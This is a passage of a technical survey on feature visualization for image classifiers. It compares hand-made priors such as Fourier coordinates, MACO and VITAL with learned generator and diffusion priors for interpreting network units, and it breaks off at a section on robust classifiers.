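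The four-pixel example shows how jitter differs from a penalty. Suppose the stripes activate the unit only when they line up with it exactly, and a shift of one pixel in either direction lowers the activation from 2.0 to 0. The same shift lowers the edge's activation from 1.5 to 1.2. Averaged over the three positions, the stripes score 0.67 and the edge 1.3, so jitter favors the edge without any penalty. But a unit that detects woven cloth would probably respond to the stripes wherever they fall, so their average would stay at 2.0 and they would still score higher than the edge.

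Jitter can therefore remove an accidental pattern and keep a real texture, as long as the unit tolerates shifts. Unlike jitter, rotation and scaling blur the finest detail a little, because they compute new pixel values by interpolating between old ones.

### Fourier coordinates and the 2017 recipe

Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, but gradient ascent on pixels treats every pixel as independent. Olah and colleagues therefore searched in coordinates that are uncorrelated across photographs. If the correlation between two pixels depends only on the distance and direction between them, the strengths of the waves that make up the image are uncorrelated. The image is then

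x = F⁻¹(w · z)

where z holds the adjustable strengths and w scales each frequency by its typical strength in photographs, roughly 1/f for a wave of frequency f.

The scaling enters the search twice, once when the gradient passes back from x to z and again when the new z becomes an image. Plain gradient ascent on z therefore changes each wave by w² times as much as ascent on pixels would. A wave ten times finer than another changes about a hundred times more slowly.

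The red, green and blue values of a pixel are also correlated, since all three tend to rise and fall with brightness. Olah and colleagues measured the covariance matrix Σ of the three colours in the training set and factored it as Σ = LLᵀ. For each pixel, the search adjusts three uncorrelated numbers c, and the pixel's colour is L·c. Equal steps in c mostly change the brightness, as differences between photographs do, and seldom produce garish colours.

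Their full recipe, which made most of the images in *Feature Visualization*, runs for 2,560 steps in these coordinates. It uses Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the size of each coordinate's step to its recent gradients, with a learning rate of 0.05. At every step it transforms the image in this order:

- pad it by 16 pixels on each side, to avoid artifacts at the border
- shift it by up to 16 pixels
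- scale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05, chosen at random
- rotate it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5
- shift it again, by up to 8 pixels
- crop away the padding

Olah and colleagues could not settle whether these coordinates act as a prior or only speed up the search. The coordinates reduce noise without other regularizers, which suggests a prior. But ordinary gradient ascent kept improving as the researchers increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that it was just slow to converge.

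In practice the difference may be small, because the search stops after a fixed number of steps, when the amplitudes of slow-changing waves are still close to their starting values. Stopping early thus works like a prior against fine detail, but its strength depends on the number of steps and the size of the gradient.

Researchers still use these tools, often in combination. *Probing the Probes* applies the 2017 method with the default rotations, scalings and crops of a public implementation. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) uses Fourier and colour coordinates for 2,048 steps, with random pixel noise that fades during the search. *Hypersolid* (2026) reconstructs images from a network's internal representation with total variation, shifts of up to 32 pixels and a blur every 50 steps. The reconstruction starts at 28 by 28 pixels and grows in stages to 224 by 224.

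*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) studies diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The search adjusts the compressed code that a decoder turns into the picture, because running the decoder at every step was about ten times slower. Most numbers in such a code normally lie between −3 and 3, and codes outside this range decode to overexposed, oversaturated images. The method therefore needs two extra penalties on the code, which act much like limits on pixel brightness.

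### MACO and larger networks

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report that the 2017 recipe fails on newer networks however many transformations they add. They used Fourier coordinates to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes from a vision transformer, then compared the average strength of each frequency with that in ImageNet photographs. The synthetic images had far more fine detail, a problem that did not occur with older networks such as VGG, a convolutional network from 2014. Fel and colleagues suspect that the boost for coarse waves stops working in very deep models. Their result suggests that Fourier coordinates are at most a weak prior, which a strong enough gradient can overcome.

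Their method, MACO, limits fine detail directly. The Fourier transform describes each wave by a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes all magnitudes at their average over ImageNet and searches only over the phases:

φ* = argmax_φ E_τ[a(τ(F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ})))]

Fel and colleagues vary the phase because experiments on human vision have shown that people recognize objects mainly by phase. MACO has no penalty weight to tune, and its only random transformations are added pixel noise and crops that keep about a quarter of the image on average. It runs for 256 steps.

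Because the magnitudes are fixed, the image as a whole cannot contain more fine detail than an average photograph. The phases can still concentrate that detail in one place by lining up the wave crests there. Optimizing an image for a unit that detects woven cloth might therefore produce the texture in one patch, but probably not across the whole frame.

Fel and colleagues scored 500 class visualizations per method on three networks. In the table, the number before each slash is the distance from an image to photographs of its class, measured in the network's intermediate layers. The number after it is the FID, which compares the set of synthetic images with a set of photographs using the features of a separate network. Lower is better for both. The pixel search used the same ten transformations as the Fourier search.

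| Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1,473 / 230.7 | 1,097 / 241.7 | 1,248 / 312.7 |
| Fourier coordinates | 1,815 / 250.3 | 1,817 / 257.8 | 1,837 / 318.2 |
| Pixels | 1,866 / 247.1 | 1,920 / 268.6 | 1,933 / 346.4 |

Six other classifiers assigned the intended class to between 48% and 97% of MACO's images, depending on the pair of networks, and to between 20% and 64% of the images made with Fourier coordinates. MACO scored higher in all 18 comparisons.

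The fixed magnitudes account for only part of this advantage. When Fel and colleagues removed the parts of MACO one after another on FlexiViT, the version with fixed magnitudes and no transformations had an FID of 324.5, slightly worse than the 312.5 for Fourier coordinates without transformations. With transformations, MACO reached about 210 and the Fourier method 259, so the fixed spectrum helped mainly in combination with the crops and noise. The crops and noise made MACO's images more realistic but lowered the class logit from 11.7 to about 5.

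Fel and colleagues caution that a realistic image doesn't necessarily explain the network well. If a network relies on an odd feature of its training data, an accurate picture of that feature may have to depart from the spectrum of photographs, which would worsen its scores on their measures.

### Building the image from many resolutions

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, use a different set of coordinates. They write the image as a sum of layers at resolutions r from 1×1 to 224×224:

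I = ½ + ½ · tanh( Σ_r resize(P_r) )

Here, resize enlarges each layer P_r to 224 by 224 pixels, and tanh keeps the result within the valid range. The search adjusts all layers at once.

A coarse layer affects large blocks of pixels, so its gradient is roughly the sum of the pixel gradients over each block. If these gradients alternate in sign, as they do in speckle, they nearly cancel. If they share a sign, they add up, and for the 1×1 layer the sum runs over all 50,176 pixels. Coarse changes for which many pixel gradients share a sign therefore grow fastest. The decomposition rules out no image, because the 224×224 layer could produce any of them by itself. As with Fourier coordinates, it works by changing the path of the search.

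Fort and Whitaker applied the method to CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with their captions. CLIP turns an image or a text into 512 numbers, and the search maximizes the similarity between the image's numbers and those of a prompt such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". The search takes 100 steps, and each step averages the gradient over three CLIP models and 32 copies of the image with random noise and shifts of up to 56 pixels.

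Optimizing the pixels directly produced speckle. Adding the shifts, noise and extra models produced some structure, and adding the layers produced coherent scenes. The strength of the frequencies in the resulting images fell off as it does in photographs, although the objective did not require this.

Fort and Whitaker show example images but no benchmark scores, and they steered the search by hand. For example, they gave the prompt "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight to stop CLIP from spelling out the target in letters. Some CLIP models produced much worse pictures than others for no obvious reason, and Fort and Whitaker have no full theory of why the method avoids speckle.

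### What a prior without classes can show

None of the priors described so far contains information about particular classes. The penalties, the transformations and MACO's average spectrum are the same for "goose" as for "cheeseburger". If one image contains a recognisable beak and another a wheel, the difference must come from the network. For example, the Swiss cross and the Brazilian flag that Fort and Whitaker made with CLIP were imperfect but easy to recognise, and building an image as a sum of components at different resolutions cannot supply the design of a flag.

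Comparisons between networks support this reading. Mahendran and Vedaldi used the same priors on three networks for the classes "black swan", "goose", "tree frog" and "cheeseburger". The images from AlexNet were blurrier than those from VGG-M, a similar network with denser filters. A deeper network, VGG-VD-16, produced larger objects, with clear feather patterns on the bird and rough skin on the frog. Mahendran and Vedaldi attributed the large green areas in some of their reconstructions of photographs to the network, because their priors treat all colours alike.

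The argument does not work in reverse, because if a part is missing, the network may not represent it, or the prior may have suppressed it as it suppressed the stripes in the four-pixel example. Selection by people cannot put a beak into an image, but it can make recognisable images seem more common than they are. Yosinski and colleagues picked their settings and many of their published images for being easy to interpret. Mahendran and Vedaldi instead showed the first few channels of each layer, and found many of them hard to interpret.

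These methods seldom get the overall layout right. Mahendran and Vedaldi could easily find parts of the object in their class images, and sometimes several whole copies, but they described the images as fragmented and scrambled. In their view, this shows that the network tolerates hidden parts and changes of pose. Nguyen and colleagues (2019) note that priors such as smoothing, jitter and realistic colour statistics match only local properties of photographs. These priors therefore don't favour a bird with one beak over a bird with five.

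Some evidence suggests that the network itself contributes to the scrambling. Mahendran and Vedaldi also searched for images that would reproduce a photograph's activations in a late layer. For a photograph of a monkey, the search produced several copies of the animal's parts at different positions and scales, and the network's response was very similar to its response to the photograph. The similarity doesn't show that late layers have no information about layout.

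Other hand-made priors do aim at the overall layout, and according to the 2019 survey they improved it somewhat. Nguyen and colleagues (2016) noticed that very strong smoothing produced a single blurred object in the middle of the frame. They therefore began with it and then refined the centre of the image for more steps than the edges. The "milk can" image made this way shows one can in the middle. Because the prior favours a single central object, the image is weak evidence that the network learned that milk cans usually appear one at a time.

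### Showing several kinds of preferred input

A single image can also mislead by showing only one of the things a unit responds to. In *Feature Visualization*, one channel in GoogLeNet produced an image with eyes and downward curves, which looked like the top of a dog's head. To check such impressions, Olah and colleagues optimized several images at once and added a term that rewards differences between them. For each image a, they computed a matrix G_a from the activations of one layer:

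G_a[i, j] = Σ_positions (activation of channel i) × (activation of channel j)

This matrix records which channels are active together and ignores where in the image it happens, so it describes texture and style. The diversity term is the negative of the similarity between these matrices, summed over all pairs of images:

D = − Σ_{a≠b} (G_a · G_b) / (‖G_a‖ ‖G_b‖)

With this term, some images for the "dog's head" channel had no eyes, and one had upward curves. Olah and colleagues concluded that the channel mostly responds to fur texture. Highly activating photographs supported this conclusion and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, which a single picture would not have shown.

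The term that pushes the images to differ can also add things unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes, and it may separate the images in unnatural ways. For a unit that responds to balls, one might want a football in one image and a golf ball in another, but the term doesn't guarantee this. Nguyen and colleagues (2019) ask how different the images should be and how to measure the difference.

Nguyen and colleagues (2016) used the starting image instead. They took the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class, grouped them into ten clusters by their activations in a late layer, and averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster. They then started a search from each average. For "bell pepper" this gave separate images of red, yellow and green peppers, alone or in groups. For "movie theater" it gave rows of seats inside and a building seen from the street by day and night.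 The colours were more natural and the layouts more coherent than in earlier work. The researchers took this as evidence that classifiers learn the global structure of objects.

The starting images come from photographs of the class, which weakens the evidence. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that an average may contain faint copies of the original photographs, and that the search may recover one of them. Some of their results do not fit that explanation. The search often departed from the outlines in the average and produced the object at a different scale. Starting images that showed stuffed or cut-open peppers led to whole peppers. For one hidden unit, starting from photographs of a white photocopier and of a truck led to a yellow dog both times. The network evidently determined much of the result in these cases. But where the final layout matches the starting layout, the experiment cannot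 show whether the network or the starting image was responsible.

### VITAL and the use of reference photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) takes much more from photographs. It matches the synthetic image to reference images instead of maximizing the activation. The references are random photographs of the class for an output unit, or patches of photographs that strongly activate a hidden unit. The search adjusts the synthetic image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of the references.

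VITAL compares distributions by ranking the values in each channel. Each value from the synthetic image gets the real value of the same rank as its target. If the synthetic image gives a channel the activations 5, 0 and 9 at three positions, and a photograph gives 1, 4 and 2, the targets are 2, 1 and 4. The search reduces the squared differences from these targets. This discourages repetition, because an image with ten beaks would have too many high values in the beak channel. For hidden units, VITAL also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit, so that grass does not appear in the picture of a beak detector merely because birds often stand on grass.

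Görgün and colleagues tested whether each network assigned the intended class to the images made from it. As an outside check, they had a CLIP model choose among the class names. They included DeepInversion, which also uses feature statistics but does not work on vision transformers. The table gives the percentage of images that received the intended class.

| Images | ResNet50, own label | ResNet50, CLIP's label | ViT-L-16, own label | ViT-L-16, CLIP's label |
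|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier coordinates | 21.30 | 6.73 | 25.30 | 1.67 |
| MACO | 29.43 | 12.87 | 44.33 | 3.93 |
| DeepInversion | 100.00 | 29.90 | – | – |
| VITAL | 99.90 | 66.62 | 99.80 | 68.17 |
| Photographs | – | 69.11 | – | 64.78 |

The networks misclassified most of the images made with MACO and with Fourier coordinates, although both methods maximize the logit of the intended class. Fel and colleagues, by contrast, found that other classifiers often recognised MACO's images. The two teams used different networks and image sizes, and the comparison seems sensitive to such details.

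VITAL's drawback is that its reference photographs carry information about the class, so a recognisable beak need not come from the network's response to "goose". Part of the matching takes place in early layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the first few layers of a classifier preserve almost everything in a photograph, so matching there could bring back details that the output unit ignores. VITAL's class images therefore show which properties of goose photographs the layers register, and these may include some that don't raise the logit.

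Reference photographs do not solve the problem of layout either. Ranking the activations discards their positions, so only the overlap between neighbouring detectors constrains where the beak goes. Görgün and colleagues report that all the methods they tested, including VITAL, have difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

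## Learned priors: generator networks and diffusion models

A learned prior replaces hand-made rules with a second neural network, trained to produce images that look like photographs. Researchers began with generator networks, which draw a whole image in one pass, and later moved to diffusion models, which turn noise into an image in many small steps. Both give far more recognisable pictures than hand-made rules do. But the second network has learned what birds look like, so a beak in the result may come from that network or from the one being studied.

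### Running the search through a generator

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), used a generator that Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox had trained to undo part of a classifier. The classifier was CaffeNet, a minor variant of AlexNet, cut off at its first fully connected layer. Each of the 4,096 units there receives input from the whole image. For a photograph x, the truncated network E returns a code h = E(x), and the generator G has to redraw the photograph from h. Training adjusted G towards three goals:

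- the pixels of G(h) should be close to those of x
- CaffeNet's convolutional layers should respond similarly to G(h) and to x
- another network, the discriminator, should be unable to tell G(h) from a photograph

The discriminator trained at the same time, so G had to keep improving to fool it.

After this training all the weights stay fixed, and the search changes only the code:

h* = argmax_h [a(G(h)) − 0.005 · ‖h‖]

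At each step, G draws an image from the current code and the classifier computes the activation a. Backpropagation then carries the gradient to the pixels and on through G to the code:

∂a/∂h = (∂G/∂h)ᵀ · ∂a/∂x

The matrix ∂G/∂h records how much each pixel changes when each code number rises slightly. If raising one number makes a wing redder across thousands of pixels, the gradient for that number adds up the effects on all those pixels. Speckle then mostly cancels out, as it does in the coarse layers of Fort and Whitaker's method, so fine patterns contribute little to the search.

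The code also needs a bound, because G was trained only on codes from real photographs. Nguyen and colleagues ran validation photographs through E, measured the standard deviation σ of each number in the code, and kept that number between 0 and 3σ during the search. The lower limit is 0 because these units never output negative values. The bound improved the images substantially, but it applies to each number separately, so it still allows combinations that no photograph would produce.

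Generators that took codes from convolutional layers produced images full of repeated fragments, while those that took codes from fully connected layers produced whole objects. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that each number in a convolutional code controls only one small area, so the search must tune each area without any number that represents the overall scene, such as whether it contains one robin or four. A number in a fully connected layer can affect the whole picture. They concluded that even a classifier's output layer retains an object's overall structure, contrary to the 2014 hypothesis that classifiers often learn only local features.

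### Terms for realism, class and noise

The generator method tended to give one picture per class. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it kept returning a close-up of a plant against a green background, much like the nine training photographs with the highest activation. To get more variety, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, replaced the search for one best image with a procedure for drawing samples:

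x ← x + ε₁ · ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ · ∂log p(c|x)/∂x + ε₃ · z

Here p(x) is the probability of x among natural images, p(c|x) is the classifier's probability for class c, and z is fresh random noise. The ε₁ term moves the image towards something more ordinary, the ε₂ term moves it towards class c, and the ε₃ term helps it move between different images of that class. If ε₁ and ε₃ are zero, the update becomes the kind of search that produces fooling images.

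No one can compute p(x) for photographs, but the update requires only the gradient of log p(x). A denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove added noise, can estimate this gradient. If the network returns R(x) for an image x and was trained with noise of small variance σ², the gradient is approximately (R(x) − x)/σ². The difference R(x) − x therefore points towards more probable images.

Nguyen and colleagues first applied this update to pixels, but the images grew blurry and barely changed over hundreds of steps. They then applied it to the generator's code, h. Adding a separate denoiser for codes helped little, but using the generator G as part of the denoiser worked well. G draws an image from h, and an encoder E reads a code back from that image. The ε₁ term then moves h towards the code E returned, which tends to be more ordinary than h when h is unrealistic.

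The best results came with ε₁ = 10⁻⁵, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 10⁻¹⁷. With so little noise, the procedure is closer to an ordinary search with a pull towards realistic codes than to true sampling. For "planetarium", Nguyen and colleagues also varied the strength of this pull. Without it, the search kept producing the same planetarium. A small pull let it move between different planetariums, and a large one overrode the classifier and produced generic images.

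A separate ImageNet classifier assigned the intended class to 59.6% of the resulting images, compared with 76.1% of real photographs. But when Nguyen and colleagues guided the generator with a captioning network instead of a classifier, some of the results were fooling images, which were unrecognisable but still scored highly for the requested caption. They suggested that the captioning network was easy to fool, that the gradients from 10 to 15 words might conflict, or that the chain of networks was too deep for the gradient to pass through well.

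### Searching through words

Diffusion models have largely replaced such generators, and many accept a text description that steers the result. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi et al., 2025) searches for text prompts to give Stable Diffusion, a widely used model of this kind.

DEXTER begins with a sentence containing blanks, such as "a picture of a ... with ... and ...". BERT, a language model, fills in the blanks, and an adjustable vector placed before the sentence influences which words it picks. Stable Diffusion generates an image from the completed sentence, and the classifier evaluates the image. The gradient then passes back through the whole chain to the vector, which is the only part that is updated.

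This gradient was too weak to be much use alone, so Carnemolla and colleagues also recorded which words had accompanied the highest activations so far and trained the vector to make BERT repeat them. They then generated 100 images per class from the final words and counted how many the classifier assigned to that class. The extra objective raised the average share from 11.83% to 75.43%.

They also compared DEXTER with descriptions that did not depend on the classifier. The test covered 30 ImageNet classes and a robust ResNet-50, a network trained to give the same answer despite small worst-case changes to the image. In 15 of the classes, such as "tiger", the network's five most important features lay on the object itself. In the other 15, such as "snorkel", they lay on things that tend to appear with the object. DiffExplainer, an earlier method, directly adjusts the vectors that represent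 the prompt, which need not correspond to real words.

| Description given to Stable Diffusion | Features on the object | Features on surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 86.40% | 43.06% |
| Description written by ChatGPT | 78.53% | 41.20% |
| DiffExplainer | 47.66% | 33.20% |
| DEXTER | 87.86% | 63.00% |

For classes such as "tiger", the class name did almost as well as the search. Stable Diffusion can already draw a tiger from the name, so a convincing tiger is little evidence about the classifier. The search's 20-point gain over the class name on the other classes is more informative, because the search had to find something that the name did not provide. But results on those classes varied widely, with standard deviations of about 39 points for the class name and 31 for DEXTER.

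### The closest distribution to natural images

Methods such as DEXTER can produce only what a text prompt can describe. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou and colleagues argue that this is too narrow for a network's internal features. They start instead by asking which distribution q(x) is closest to the distribution of natural images, p(x), among those whose images have an average activation of at least m.

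They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q‖p) = Σ_x q(x) · log(q(x)/p(x))

which is zero when q and p are the same and grows as q puts weight on images that are rare under p. To minimize it, introduce a multiplier λ for the required activation and μ for the condition that the probabilities sum to one:

Σ q log(q/p) − λ(Σ q·a − m) + μ(Σ q − 1)

Setting the derivative with respect to each q(x) to zero gives

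log(q(x)/p(x)) + 1 − λa(x) + μ = 0

and therefore

q(x) = p(x) · exp(λa(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Raising m raises λ, and λ = 0 gives back natural images. Zhou and colleagues call this the KL-minimal soft-constraint principle. The constraint is soft because only the average activation has to reach m, so individual images may fall below it.

To see that no other choice does better, take any distribution q′ that also meets the requirement. Since log(q/p) = λa − log Z,

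KL(q′‖p) = KL(q′‖q) + λ · (average activation under q′) − log Z

For q itself the same expression is λm − log Z. The average activation under q′ is at least m, so

KL(q′‖p) ≥ KL(q‖p) + KL(q′‖q)

Every alternative is farther from natural images than q is, by at least the alternative's distance from q. This inequality also gives the minimum extra distance that results from searching over prompts. If no prompt produces a distribution close to q, even the best prompt produces one that is farther from natural images than necessary.

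An invented example shows how much q depends on p. Suppose there are only three kinds of image, with the shares and activations in the table. The last two columns give their shares under q.

| Kind of image | Share under p | Activation | Share at λ = 1 | Share at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs without the feature | about 90% | 1 | 54.6% | 0.0002% |
| Photographs with the feature | about 10% | 3 | 44.9% | 0.008% |
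| Noise | 0.0001% | 10 | 0.5% | 99.99% |

At λ = 1, the relative weights are 0.9 · e¹ ≈ 2.45, 0.1 · e³ ≈ 2.01 and 0.000001 · e¹⁰ ≈ 0.02. Almost half the samples show the feature, and noise is rare. At λ = 3, the weight of noise becomes 0.000001 · e³⁰ ≈ 10.7 million, compared with about 810 for photographs with the feature. Nearly every sample is now a fooling image, although only λ has changed.

Noise becomes more common than photographs with the feature when λ exceeds about 1.6. If the prior gave noise a share of 10⁻¹⁵ instead, this would happen only above about 4.6, and at λ = 3 the feature would appear in 97.8% of samples. The outcome depends on how improbable noise is under the prior relative to how strongly the search rewards activation. If a generator could not produce noise, its share under the prior would be zero and noise would not appear at any value of λ.

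Dai, Lu and Wu derived a distribution of the same form from a classifier, but with white noise as p. As in their case, finding the most probable image under q is activation maximization with a penalty, here −log p(x)/λ.

Zhou and colleagues object that such a peak need not resemble a typical sample. In white noise, the most probable image is uniform grey, yet almost every sample looks like static. They prove that, for a Gaussian distribution, the chance of a sample falling much closer to the peak than usual shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions.

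### Guiding a diffusion model

Zhou and colleagues developed EnergyDPS to draw samples from q instead of finding its peak. It uses a diffusion model trained on ImageNet as p. At every denoising step, the diffusion model estimates the finished image. EnergyDPS computes the activation on this estimate and shifts the noisy image along the activation's gradient, and λ controls the strength of the shift. The method needs no text or additional training.

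The samples follow q only approximately. Exact sampling would require knowing how q and p differ at every noise level, and learning this would mean training an extra network for each feature. EnergyDPS also switches the guidance off whenever the activation exceeds a set cap, which departs further from the formula.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on DINOv3, a large vision model, using features that a sparse autoencoder variant had extracted from one of the model's layers. For 100 randomly chosen features, they tuned EnergyDPS, DiffExplainer and MACO, which fixes an image's frequency spectrum, so that their images activated the features to a similar degree. Four people, who did not know which method had made the images, rated sets of four images from 1 to 4 on how clearly each set showed a common concept.

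All four people gave EnergyDPS a higher average rating than MACO, three of them by 0.13, 0.34 and 0.42 points and the fourth by 2.55. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than its size. The ratings measure how clear the concept looked, and a clear concept may still be the wrong one.

Zhou and colleagues also varied the activation. For one feature, guided samples moved steadily away from the diffusion model's ordinary output as the average activation rose from about 6 to 16. For another, samples with a low activation showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, while samples with a high activation showed a tennis ball. A single image at the highest activation would have shown the ball and might have left out the court.

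### The same generator with different classifiers

Researchers can test what the generator contributes by keeping it fixed and changing the classifier. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained three CaffeNets, each on the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes plus 1,000 classes of altered copies of the same photographs. They cut the copies into quarters and rearranged them for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the copies for the third.

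They then used the same generator for all the output units. Units trained on ordinary photographs often gave coherent objects in realistic colours. Units trained on altered photographs gave cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, depending on the network. The generator could draw a cut-up bird when the classifier favoured one, so it does not force a coherent layout on every image. This is the best evidence that some of the structure in these pictures comes from the classifier.

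The supplement to *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* describes a related test on units that gave partial or oddly framed objects, including those for "school bus" and several dogs. Nguyen and colleagues took five such classes, moved every photograph with a standard view, such as a whole bus, into a new class, and retrained the network. The new units produced whole buses with wheels and windows, and a terrier standing on its feet. In these cases, the generator could draw the whole object, and the original pictures had been fragmentary because the training photographs mixed standard views with others.

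Only 2% of the original "school bus" photographs showed a standard view, compared with 49% for "brambling", a bird that gave good images from the start. But the share of standard views cannot fully explain image quality, since "cup" had 18% and gave poor images, while "joystick" had 19% and often gave good ones.

Although the generator was trained on ImageNet, it produced realistic alleys and hotel rooms for a network trained to classify 205 kinds of scene. Nguyen and colleagues also generated frame sequences for a network that recognises human activities in video, and the frames did not follow smoothly from one another. This was only weak evidence that the network made little use of frame order, because the generator draws each frame separately and has no prior over motion. They therefore shuffled the frames of a real video and found that its classification hardly changed.

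Carnemolla and colleagues made a similar comparison with DEXTER. They trained two classifiers to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties, one on balanced data and the other on data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older. DEXTER generated 50 images for each class, and a language model summarised captions of them. The summaries described an excess of men in the younger group and of women in the older for the second classifier, but not for the first.

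But the summaries for the second classifier also listed biases in skin tone and facial features, which the researchers had not introduced. These could have come from the photographs, Stable Diffusion or the language model. DEXTER's search for words gave a clearer result on a set of bird photographs in which most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. It found "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for "landbird", and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for "waterbird". Stable Diffusion can draw both kinds of bird, so the search probably found backgrounds instead of birds because of the classifier.

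Zhou and colleagues kept the diffusion model and the vision network fixed and changed only the target. They generated images for 100 random units and 100 of the extracted features, and had a language model, GPT-5.4, rate the images. It scored 74% of the features above the threshold for a clear concept, but only 28% of the units, so the diffusion model evidently does not make every target look coherent.

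### The missing untrained classifier

The most direct test of the generator's contribution would use a classifier with random weights. If its "lion" unit also led to clear pictures of animals, the animals would have to come from the generator. The literature on these generator and diffusion methods seems to contain no such test.

In the supplement to their 2016 paper, Nguyen and colleagues visualized a CaffeNet every 10,000 training steps. The images were blurry at first and became clearer as accuracy rose. Early in training, images for the "swimming trunks" unit showed people against a blue ocean, and they showed the clothing itself only after about 300,000 steps. The generator stayed the same throughout, so this change must have come from the classifier.

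They also trained networks on 10% and 25% of the ImageNet photographs. These networks reached accuracies of 20.2% and 31.5% on new photographs, compared with 57.4% for the network trained on the full data. The images generated for them were worse but still recognisable. This does not show that the generator invented the images, because a network that is right a fifth of the time across 1,000 classes has learned a great deal. It does show that a classifier can yield clear pictures without being accurate.

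### Different generators with the same network

The opposite test keeps the network and replaces the generator. Zhou and colleagues repeated their experiment on DINOv3 with a diffusion model trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. One automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.579 to 0.479, and another barely changed, from 6.78 to 6.74. They concluded that an explanation has to be understood relative to the prior used to produce it. However, both measures assess how good an image looks, not whether a person would name the same concept for a feature under both priors, which is the more important question.

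The 2016 generator's code is a layer of CaffeNet, so when the target is also CaffeNet, the search adjusts numbers that closely correspond to the target's own responses. The images were best for CaffeNet, worse for GoogLeNet and worst for ResNet-50, although ResNet-50 is the most accurate of the three. Nguyen and colleagues could not tell whether the mismatch between networks or the greater depth was responsible. In either case, a poorer image from ResNet-50 does not mean that it learned less about the object.

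A cleaner design, which none of these studies used, would train one generator on all of ImageNet and another on all of it except, for example, lions, then use both to visualize the same "lion" unit. The captioning experiment offers only a hint. The generator produced poor images for "people" and "giraffe", which are not classes in its training set, but adequate ones for "woman" and "tarmac", which are not ImageNet classes either. The captioning network also had problems.

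Studying a diffusion model's own features makes this comparison impossible, because the network under study also supplies the prior. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* starts each search from a picture that the model made while the researchers artificially amplified the target feature. Without this starting picture, every search they tried ended in high-frequency noise. However, the starting pictures for one feature were mostly plain grey-blue, so they did not supply the human figures that the search produced. These figures matched the images that normally activate the feature.

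### What the activation can settle

The evidence does not support the idea that a picture with a higher activation is a better account of the unit. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its picture was. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, two ordinary channels reached activations of 14.3 and 11.7, against normal peaks of at most 5 and 3.5, but their pictures were largely incoherent. A sparse autoencoder feature reached 10.6, against a normal maximum of about 4, and its picture showed a clear diagonal pattern.

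Very different images can activate a feature about equally. Zhou and colleagues guided a diffusion model towards one feature and, at the same time, towards a description of a great white shark under water. When they strengthened the guidance from the description while keeping the feature's activation between 16.1 and 17.7, the content of the images changed greatly. When they replaced the description with a reference image, the samples came to resemble that image while the activation stayed about the same.

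The formula for q shows why this matters for natural-image priors too. For two images x₁ and x₂,

q(x₁)/q(x₂) = p(x₁)/p(x₂) · exp(λ(a(x₁) − a(x₂)))

If their activations are equal, the exponential is 1, and the prior alone decides which image is more likely to appear.

With a learned prior, a feature can appear in a synthetic image even if it has no effect on the unit. Nguyen and colleagues argued that if a synthetic image for a "lawn mower" unit contains grass, one can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to grass. But suppose that 95% of photographs of mowers show grass, and that grass makes no difference to the unit. Then 95% of the samples will also show grass. If grass instead raises the activation by 0.5, the odds of grass at λ = 2 rise from 19:1 to about 52:1, so 98% of samples will show it. Someone looking at a few pictures could not tell 95% from 98%.

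Removing the grass from an image and measuring the activation again would show whether the unit responds to grass or the prior added it. Counting how often grass appears at several values of λ would also show this, since the frequency should stay constant only if the unit ignores grass. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior can also hide evidence that matters to the network but does not look natural.

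## Changing the network instead of the image prior

The priors described so far constrain the search and leave the network unchanged. The alternative is to use a plain search and train the network differently. In 2019, researchers found that plain gradient ascent on a robust classifier produces pictures people can recognise. These pictures depend little, if at all, on an image prior, but they come from a different network.

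### Training on the worst small change

Ordinary training lowers the average loss L(x, y) over photographs x with labels y. The loss is usually −log P_y, where P_y is the probability the network gives to the right class. Adversarial training instead looks for the weights θ that solve

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L_θ(x + δ, y) ]

For each photograph, an inner search finds the change δ that raises the loss most, and training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered photograph. The inner search is gradient ascent on pixels, as in activation maximization, except that the altered photograph must stay within a distance ε of the original.

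The experimenter chooses ε and the measure of distance. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For ImageNet they set ε = 3 and ran the inner search for seven steps. A change of that size, spread evenly over an image's 150,528 numbers, alters each by 3/√150,528 ≈ 0.008, or about two of the 255 brightness levels. A change of the same size could instead turn three black pixels white. Other researchers limit the largest change to any single number, often to 4/255.

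### Plain gradient ascent on robust classifiers

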